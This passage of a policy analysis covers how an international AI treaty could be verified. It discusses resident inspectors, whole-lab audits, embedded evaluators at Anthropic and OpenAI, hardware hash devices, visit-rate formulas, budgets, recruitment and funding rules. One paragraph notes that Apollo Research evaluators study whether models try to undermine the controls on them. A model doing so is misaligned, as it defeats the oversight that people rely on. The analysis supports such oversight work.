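Resident inspectors can also miss a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid over several years, while NRC inspectors were stationed at the plant. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection largely to spare its owner the cost. Moving residents every few years would not have prevented the postponement, because officials at headquarters made the decision.

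### Auditors inside whole laboratories

Inspectors could watch the companies that use AI chips instead of the chips themselves. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) calls this "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They would see about as much as a company's head of security but could not change anything. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so Choussat and Khoja think inspectors would mainly need permission to read existing records. AI systems could help inspectors search those records.

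Auditors could enforce rules that cannot be checked by counting chips. For example, they could examine the jobs that use the most computing to find out whether a company lets AI systems run research by themselves. They could also measure how much a model improves in post-training, the further training it receives after its main run. Auditing developers would take fewer people than monitoring data centres, since six auditors at each of 10 to 20 developers would total 60 to 120.

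The main weakness is that the logs would probably miss a secret government project, which is unlikely to use a company's ordinary servers and messages. Choussat and Khoja propose looking for hidden projects by comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with declared computing, then checking satellite images and electricity use. For China, this would work only if auditors could also trust Chinese chipmakers' records.

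Choussat and Khoja respond to the espionage objection by arguing that states can already steal most AI secrets through cyberattacks, bribery and staff who change jobs. This is fairly convincing for research ideas, which employees carry in their heads. It is less so for model weights and unpublished plans, because an inspector could read everything with one login, while a spy has to work to get each secret. Governments that worry about what a short visit exposes would probably worry much more about an inspector with that access.

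### The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two American companies have begun to let outsiders in voluntarily. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

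Anthropic announced in October that it had begun hosting outside evaluators, starting with six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction.

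Other evaluators have weaker rights. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets conditions for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they assess.

OpenAI had tried a more limited arrangement before Altman's pledge. For three weeks in July and August, two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher. The researchers worked under escort on devices that never left the building. The non-profits gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and they could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

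OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a larger programme with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the four organisations can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work.

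These limits have drawn criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

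Even with full access, evaluators invited by a company would do a different job from treaty inspectors.

| | Evaluator invited by a company | Inspector under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The company | Governments or the treaty's technical body |
| Basis for access | An agreement with the company | The host state's treaty obligation |
| Main task | Assess models and safety practices | Check limits on training and research |
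| Who receives the findings | The company, and the public after redactions | The governments in the agreement |
| Consequence of refusing access | Public criticism | Possible loss of the use of the chips |

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. A financial auditor with similar ties might have to step aside.

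Anthropic has tried to limit conflicts of interest. METR's team there does not share its work with colleagues, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since a bank cannot choose its regulator or dismiss the examiners.

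The programmes show that outsiders can work inside an AI company without stopping its research. They also suggest that whole-lab inspection would meet strong resistance. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR partly because the evaluators might also work for other companies, and it would have much more reason to withhold it from Chinese government inspectors.

### Verification devices and a shared data centre

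Devices could eventually do part of the inspectors' work and reveal less. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), propose combining simple devices in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides trust. One version would work as follows:

1. A device on the network cables records hashes of all the data entering and leaving a group of chips.
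2. The host later sends the original data, including code and model weights, to the shared data centre in encrypted form.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes.
4. They test whether the work broke the rules. The inspecting state can keep some of its tests secret so that the host cannot prepare for them.
5. The inspecting state receives only the result.

The two states would build, maintain and guard the shared data centre together, but neither could read the data inside. In another version, the confidential computing features already in some AI chips would produce the hashes. Running both versions at once would make cheating harder.

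Harack and colleagues prefer separate devices to new features inside AI chips. Nobody can check the whole structure of a leading chip without destroying it, so a state could never be sure that a rival's chip had no hidden functions. A network device can be much simpler, and the two states could make it together in an older chip factory.

Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers might design, build and deploy such devices in as little as several months of focused work, but that the full system would take a few years. They judge that states cannot yet verify limits on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. The shared data centre does not exist, and its design is still a research problem. It is also uncertain how secure confidential computing is and how much the network devices would cost at scale.

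Scher and Thiergart find that greater physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. For example, inspectors can already count chips and install cameras, even before chips can reliably report their own location. Access is a poorer substitute when inspectors need to determine what a computing job did. Under the draft treaty, which Scher helped write, inspectors would likewise stay on site until engineers had developed secure monitoring inside chips, which the drafters expect to take two to five years.

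Harack and colleagues consider human inspectors too unreliable, and too great a security risk, to support an agreement alone, but useful as a second check that states could set up quickly. Choussat and Khoja would rely on inspectors for years. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can train efficiently across many small sites and that an agreement must also cover secret military work. There would then be too many sites to station permanent inspectors at each one, and states would keep inspectors out of some of them. Choussat and Khoja assume that the important work happens in a few companies whose governments have agreed to open them to inspectors.

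### When permanence is worth its price

Resident inspectors have the greatest advantage over visiting teams when violations are short. Suppose a resident has a 10% chance of noticing a violation on any day it is under way. A visiting team comes on one random day a month and has a 90% chance of noticing a violation that is under way that day. If a violation lasts 30 days, the resident has a 96% chance of detecting it and the visitors have a 90% chance. If it lasts three days and leaves no trace, the chances are 27% and 9%. The resident's figures assume that each day's chance is independent, which would not hold if the resident made the same tour every day.

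Monitoring every site above a threshold would remove most disputes over which sites to select, but states could still argue about how each site is monitored. The draft treaty would allow sensitive sites, such as military ones, to have more instruments and give foreign inspectors less access. The drafters acknowledge that states may see such differences as unfair.

Choosing who employs the residents involves a trade-off between capture and espionage. A Chinese official stationed at an American developer is unlikely to become too sympathetic to it but may well pass on its secrets. An American evaluator who knows the staff socially is a smaller security risk but may be slower to accuse them. Regular rotation reduces the risk of capture, but each new inspector is another person who has seen the site. Seven-year postings would also be long for AI, since a site might replace its chips more than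 once in that time.

Resident inspectors are expensive, so they make most sense at the leading developers and the largest sites. Putting two at each of the 30 largest data centres and six auditors at each of 20 developers would require 180 people, fewer than the number of inspectors the IAEA had in 2018. Those 30 sites hold only about a third of the world's AI compute, so the inspectorate would still need to visit the others at random. Installed devices could later let inspectors visit less often, but they would still have to come to check that nobody had altered a device or run a cable around it.

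## What inspection rate and budget an AI regime would need

An inspectorate can calculate how many visits it needs once negotiators agree on how long to assume a violation would last and how sure they want to be of catching it. On the assumptions below, each AI site would need about 11.5 visits a year, or about 2.3 if operators kept trustworthy records for a year. At the OPCW's average cost per inspection, the visits would cost between €11 million a year for 30 sites with such records and €545 million a year for 300 sites without them. None of the earlier agreements set its number of visits this way.

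### How the earlier cases compare

| | OPCW (OCPFs only) | IAEA | 1963 test-ban talks | New START | Draft superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the number of visits | Members, through the budget | The Secretariat, from technical goals and within a budget | National leaders | The treaty | A technical body |
| Visits per site a year | 0.03 | About 2 | Three or seven for the whole country | About 0.5 in Russia | Continuous monitoring |
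| Choice of sites | Weighted lottery | A plan for each state, plus some random visits | Unidentified seismic events | The inspecting side chooses | Every cluster above 16 H100s |
| Notice | 5 days | None to a week | Never agreed | 32 hours | None |
| Cost per visit | €116,000–158,000 | About €50,000 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Main dispute | Risk or geographical spread | Treating states differently | The number of visits, and spying | Access after 2020 | Secrecy at sensitive sites |

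In the four historical cases, governments limited the number of visits for reasons other than the chance of catching a violation. The IAEA comes closest to calculating the number from that chance, but its budget still limits what it can do. In every case, states also worried about what inspectors might see or whom they would visit most.

The disputes differ according to who makes the decisions. In 1963 the number of inspections was undecided, so leaders argued about it. OPCW and IAEA members leave much of the choice of sites to a secretariat, so they argue about its methods. The New START parties agreed in advance on the number of inspections and how to choose sites, and later argued about whether inspectors could enter the country.

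A treaty can also make its limits easier to change. *Article X* from If Anyone Builds It, part of a draft treaty related to the one in the table, would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any country, the same number as the OPCW's ceiling for OCPFs and Schedule 3 plants. However, a majority of the draft treaty's Executive Council could change that limit.

### The visits needed to catch a three-month run

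Suppose that a developer carries out a prohibited training run at a declared site for three months. Inspectors arrive without notice at random times, and each visit has an 80% chance of finding the run. Then

detection probability = 1 − e^(−0.8 × rate × window)

The rate is the average number of visits a year, the window is the number of years in which a visit could find the run, and e is about 2.718. The average number of successful visits is 0.8 times the rate times the window. If visits come at random, the chance that none succeeds is e raised to the negative of that average.

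For a 90% chance of detecting a run, inspectors need an average of 2.3 successful visits during the period when it can be detected. If a visit can find the run only while it is under way, that period is 0.25 years and the site needs 11.5 visits a year. If the operator keeps trustworthy records for a year after the run, the period is 1.25 years and the site needs 2.3 visits a year.

Records help most with short runs. The table adds the 29-day and three-day runs from earlier examples.

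| Length of the run | Visits a year without lasting records | Visits a year with records kept for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| 29 days | 36 | 2.7 |
| 3 days | 350 | 2.9 |

Inspectors who rely on records may arrive too late. At 2.3 visits a year, they have a 37% chance of finding the three-month run while it is under way and a 53% chance of finding it afterwards, when the developer may already have the finished model.

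This weakens deterrence. Suppose that stopping a run early removes all its value, but a developer that finishes a run keeps the model even if inspectors discover the violation later. With 11.5 visits, a developer gains from a violation only if the model is worth more than nine times the penalty. With 2.3 visits and records, that threshold falls to about 1.4 times the penalty. The schedule with fewer visits would need a penalty about six times as large to deter the same violation.

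Trustworthy records of this kind do not yet exist at AI sites. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the verification tools are not ready. He expects a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors could confirm that a site was switched off much more easily than they could tell permitted from prohibited work, but the lost computing would cost far more than the visits.

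The assumed 80% chance that a visit finds the run is also optimistic for early inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scale for AI audits by Brundage and colleagues, who consider the highest level not yet feasible. That level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and monitoring designed to catch deception. If the chance were only 40%, the site would need twice as many visits, or 23 a year without records and 4.6 with them.

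Raising the target from 90% to 99% would also double the number of visits. Lowering it to 50% would cut the number to 3.5 without records and 0.7 with them. No calculation can show which target is right, and politicians may keep raising it. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* warns that domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance.

Inspectors would be more likely to detect a three-month run if they visited on one random day in each calendar month. Even if the operator started the run just after a visit, at least two more would follow before it ended, giving a 96% chance of detection. But unlike under fully random visits, an operator visited on the second day of the month would know that it had about four weeks without another, enough for several three-day runs.

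### The cost for 30 sites and for 300

The OPCW's verification budget comes to about €158,000 for each industry inspection. The next table uses that figure and one three times as high.

| Sites | Visits a year | Cost at €158,000 a visit | Cost at €474,000 a visit | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, with records | 69 | €11 million | €33 million | 19–58 |
| 30, without records | 345 | €55 million | €164 million | 95–290 |
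| 300, with records | 690 | €109 million | €327 million | 190–580 |
| 300, without records | 3,450 | €545 million | €1,635 million | 950–2,900 |

The higher cost per visit is plausible because AI inspections could take longer than chemical ones. The IAEA spends about €11,000 for each day an inspector is in the field. At that rate, €158,000 would pay for 14 inspector-days and €474,000 for 43. The earlier estimates for a site with 100,000 chips mostly ranged from 12 to 60 inspector-days a visit, depending on what inspectors were looking for. The numbers of inspectors in the table are based on 14 or 43 inspector-days a visit and 51 days on site per inspector each year, which is roughly the IAEA's average.

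Many of an inspectorate's costs are fixed, so each visit would probably cost more than €158,000 if there were only 69 a year, and could cost less if there were 3,450. The totals also leave out most headquarters costs. The OPCW spends about 2.4 times its verification budget on verification, administration and other regular work combined. At the same ratio, an inspectorate that spent €109 million a year on visits would spend about €265 million in total. It would also need a reserve, because the number of random visits would vary from year to year. With an average of 69 a year, about one year in 20 would have 83 or more.

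Covering only 30 sites is much cheaper, and some proposals would limit inspections in a similar way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. However, a violator could avoid these inspections by using a smaller site.

Remote inspections could fill some of the gaps between visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes video walkthroughs in which an auditor tells the operator where to point the camera. These take fewer resources than a visit, but an operator could stage them or generate the video with AI. An inspectorate could use them to decide which site to visit next, but should not count them as visits in the detection formula.

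Stationing permanent inspectors at the largest sites would cost about as much as visiting them frequently. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at frontier AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. If each of the 30 largest sites had four resident inspectors paid $130,000 and one engineer paid $500,000, salaries would total $30.6 million a year. If housing, offices and equipment doubled that, the total would be $61.2 million (about €53 million), almost the same as the cost of 345 visits.

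For that money, residents would be better at catching short runs. In the earlier example, a resident had a 10% chance of noticing a violation on any day, which gives a 95% chance of catching a 29-day run. Random visits at a rate of 11.5 a year would have about a 52% chance of catching the same run.

The inspectorate would spend about €151 million a year to keep resident inspectors at the 30 largest sites and visit each of the other 270 an average of 2.3 times a year. This looks like better value than visiting all 300 sites 11.5 times a year, but only if the smaller sites have trustworthy records. If visits cost three times as much, the total would be about €347 million a year.

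### Baker's comparison with nuclear inspections

Baker's 2023 study is one of the few attempts to estimate what AI inspections would cost. It compares them with IAEA safeguards and concludes that their direct costs would be "lower than or roughly similar to" those of the nuclear inspections. Baker uses "roughly similar" to mean less than ten times as large, so AI inspections could cost several times as much as nuclear ones and still fit his conclusion. The study does not give a total cost or a number of inspectors.

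Baker made three comparisons:

- **Inspections.** The IAEA reported 2,900 field inspections in 2019 and again in 2020. Baker cited estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres in the world, and assumed that far fewer held the most advanced AI chips.
- **Items examined.** The IAEA checked 25,000 seals a year, and Baker estimated that its inspectors also examined about 140,000 other items. He calculated that AI inspectors would need to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting a serious violation.
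- **Interruptions.** He assumed that a nuclear facility loses two days of production a year to inspections, at a cost of 0.002% of world economic output. His figure for AI was 0.006%, on the deliberately extreme assumption that AI chips produced the world's entire output.

The first comparison still holds for large sites. If unlisted sites average 50 megawatts, there are about 480 AI sites in total, which is within Baker's range. Visiting each one 2.3 times a year would take about 1,100 inspections, fewer than the IAEA makes. Without lasting records, each site would need 11.5 visits a year, or about 5,500 in total, almost twice the IAEA's number. If inspectors also had to cover many 10-megawatt sites, there might be 2,000 sites in total, requiring 23,000 visits a year at the same rate. That would still pass Baker's test, but it would require a very different institution.

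However, Baker counted inspections without adjusting for their length. The IAEA's 3,000 or so verifications take about 14,000 days of inspectors' time a year. With records, 690 AI visits would take about 9,700 days if each took 14 days, and about 30,000 if each took 43. The most demanding programme, with 3,450 visits of 43 days each, would take almost 150,000 days, more than ten times the IAEA's effort. It would therefore fail even Baker's generous test.

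He allowed for 2.5 billion chips that a violator might use, and despite the building boom, the world's stock is still well below that. It was equivalent to about 31 million H100s in September 2026, on the estimate used earlier. If that total tripled every year, roughly the recent pace at the sites Epoch lists, it would reach 2.5 billion in about four years. The number of physical chips would grow more slowly because new chips are faster.

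More chips also do not necessarily mean more visits. The number of visits depends mainly on the number of sites, and the sample size at each site depends on the share of chips involved in a violation. Mondaq's *Geopolitics, AI, And Data Center Development* reports that the number of the largest cloud data centres is on track to double every five years, which is much slower than the growth in computing power.

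A more serious problem is Baker's assumption that a violator would need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. Ten thousand H100s running for a year at 40% of peak speed perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a violator would need only about 80 chips for a year. By Baker's formula, inspectors would have to examine about 900,000 of the world's 31 million H100-equivalents each year, more than five times the number of items in his IAEA estimate. His result therefore supports using inspections to enforce a high training limit much more strongly than it supports using them to enforce a low one.

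Baker also warned that states might be less willing to pay for AI verification than for nuclear verification, because AI security was a lower priority for them. That may have changed since 2023, but even nuclear inspectors are short of money. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists a growing safeguards workload and ongoing budget constraints among the agency's challenges.

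*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) later reviewed the budgets of 20 international bodies and estimated that one enforcing AI standards would cost $50 million to $500 million a year. The programme for 300 sites with records would cost about $125 million before headquarters costs, which is within that range, but visits to 300 sites without records would cost about $627 million. Curl did not calculate a number of inspections, so the agreement between the two methods only weakly supports either. He also thought political obstacles would matter more than money.

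### Compared with other spending on AI

Governments spend little on testing AI. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the main federal testing agency in the United States has $15 million a year and Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. At the OPCW's average cost per visit, the American budget would pay for about 83 visits, more than the 69 needed for 30 sites with records. Visits to 300 sites with records would cost about 1.4 times the British institute's budget.

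These agencies mainly study what AI models can do, so an inspectorate would add to their work and could not replace it. The inspectorate might also need some of the same expensive tools. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used $400,000 worth of AI processing to investigate the 2026 hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. That is more than twice the average cost of an OPCW visit, and OpenAI paid for the credits. An inspectorate that relied on AI systems to read millions of log entries would need its own computing budget.

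Inspections would cost little compared with data centres. Mondaq values the data-centre industry at $200 billion and cites a forecast that spending on the largest data centres will exceed $1.5 trillion a year by 2034. Even 3,450 visits would cost $627 million in total, about 0.3% of the industry's value and 0.04% of the forecast annual spending.

Inspecting a single site would also cost little compared with its chips. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, a site with 100,000 of them would have about $3.1 billion worth of chips. Visiting it 11.5 times a year would cost about $2.1 million, or less than 0.1% of that. Companies would probably worry more about lost computing time and exposed secrets. Scher and Thiergart, for example, call giving international inspectors even temporary access to code "extremely costly".

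### Recruiting inspectors

Recruiting inspectors may be harder than funding them. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. An AI inspectorate covering 300 sites would need at least 190 if it had good records and at least 950 if it didn't. It would also compete for staff with some of the world's best-paying employers. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that almost 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them.

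Most inspectors would not need those skills. Technicians could read serial numbers, check seals and count racks after a few months' training. The inspectorate would need AI engineers mainly to analyse logs, rerun parts of jobs and recognise false explanations. Employing 38 of its 190 inspectors as engineers on $500,000, instead of the $130,000 paid to the rest, would increase salaries by about €12 million and add about 11% to the €109 million cost of the visits.

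Paying some inspectors almost four times as much as their colleagues would cause resentment, and an organisation with civil-service pay scales might not allow it. The inspectorate could instead borrow engineers from governments or universities for a year or two. Borrowing them from AI companies would be riskier, because they might inspect a former employer's rival or take what they had learned back to a company. Banning inspectors from working for an inspected company for a year after they leave would reduce that risk but make the job less attractive.

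The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. With the same limit, an inspectorate of 190 would have to replace at least 27 people a year. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect AI inspectors to need constantly revised procedures, since AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Technicians and managers could have permanent jobs, while engineers with recent experience of AI hardware could serve for two or three years. This would preserve the inspectorate's knowledge of each site and keep its engineering expertise current.

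### Who should pay

Who pays for the inspections determines who can stop them. The table divides €109 million among the 22 states in the earlier example, where the United States has 200 sites, China has 60 and the others have two each.

| Rule | Largest payer | Yearly payment | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Every state pays the same | €5 million | 4.5% |
| By computing power | United States | €85 million | 78% |
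| Fee on operators | Five largest owners of AI compute, together | €77 million | 71% |

Equal shares protect the inspectorate best if one member stops paying. Losing one contribution would cut visits per site from 2.3 to 2.2 and the detection probability from 90% to about 89%. But a small state would pay €5 million, although inspecting its two sites would cost only about €0.7 million. Developing countries raised a similar concern about nuclear inspections, fearing that new measures would take money from technical assistance, according to a history of the IAEA that Baker quotes. Equal shares would work better in an agreement between only the United States and China, where each would pay about €55 million.

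Charging members by their computing power follows common practice. Curl cites the International Maritime Organization, which charges members by the size of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization, which charges them by their share of trade. The states with the most AI compute also require the most inspection. But if the United States withheld its whole contribution, the remaining money would pay for only about half a visit per site each year, and the probability of detection would fall from 90% to about 40%.

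A fee on operators would make the inspectorate less dependent on national budgets. Curl suggests that 45 leading AI companies could each pay about $200,000 for an audit. That would raise roughly $10 million a year, only about 8% of the cost of visiting 300 sites with records. A charge on computing power could cover the full cost. Owners of the world's 31 million H100-equivalents would need to pay about $4 a year per H100-equivalent, or about $20 for the schedule without records.

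Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that Plan A, a proposed US–China deal on AI chips, might raise chip prices by a few percent. The fee would account for very little of that increase. Stronger security and new chip software would probably cost operators more than the fee.

A charge for each visit would be simpler to collect, but small sites would pay more per chip. At 11.5 visits a year, a site with 100,000 chips would pay about $21 a chip, and one with 10,000 would pay about $210. Operators might also resent paying for extra visits prompted by someone else's false tip. A charge based on computing power would avoid both problems, but it would give operators a reason to declare fewer chips, so inspectors would have to check the declarations used for billing.

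The usual objection to such fees is that inspectors become reluctant to offend the companies that pay them. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that independent AI evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, which a California legislator described as a possible conflict of interest. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares these evaluators with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could go to a competitor if one refused to give the top rating.

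That comparison counts strongly against letting companies choose their auditors, but less against a treaty inspectorate, because an operator could not hire a different one. Lee and Hedlin recommend that an industry body or government agency choose and pay the auditors of American AI companies. An inspectorate could go further by collecting the fee into a common fund and choosing every team itself, so that no operator paid for its own inspection.

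The host government could still order its companies not to pay. Operators should therefore pay a year in advance, and any site that does not pay should lose its permission to operate the chips. This would be hard to enforce against the United States or China, but a refusal would be an obvious breach of the agreement, while a late contribution to an international budget is much easier to excuse.

The treaty would also need a penalty for governments that pay late. Curl notes that international organisations can withhold privileges, such as voting rights, from members in arrears. An AI inspectorate could withhold its findings about other countries' sites until a government had paid, but keep inspecting that government's own sites. The United States would then have a reason to pay, because otherwise it would stop learning what inspectors had found in China.
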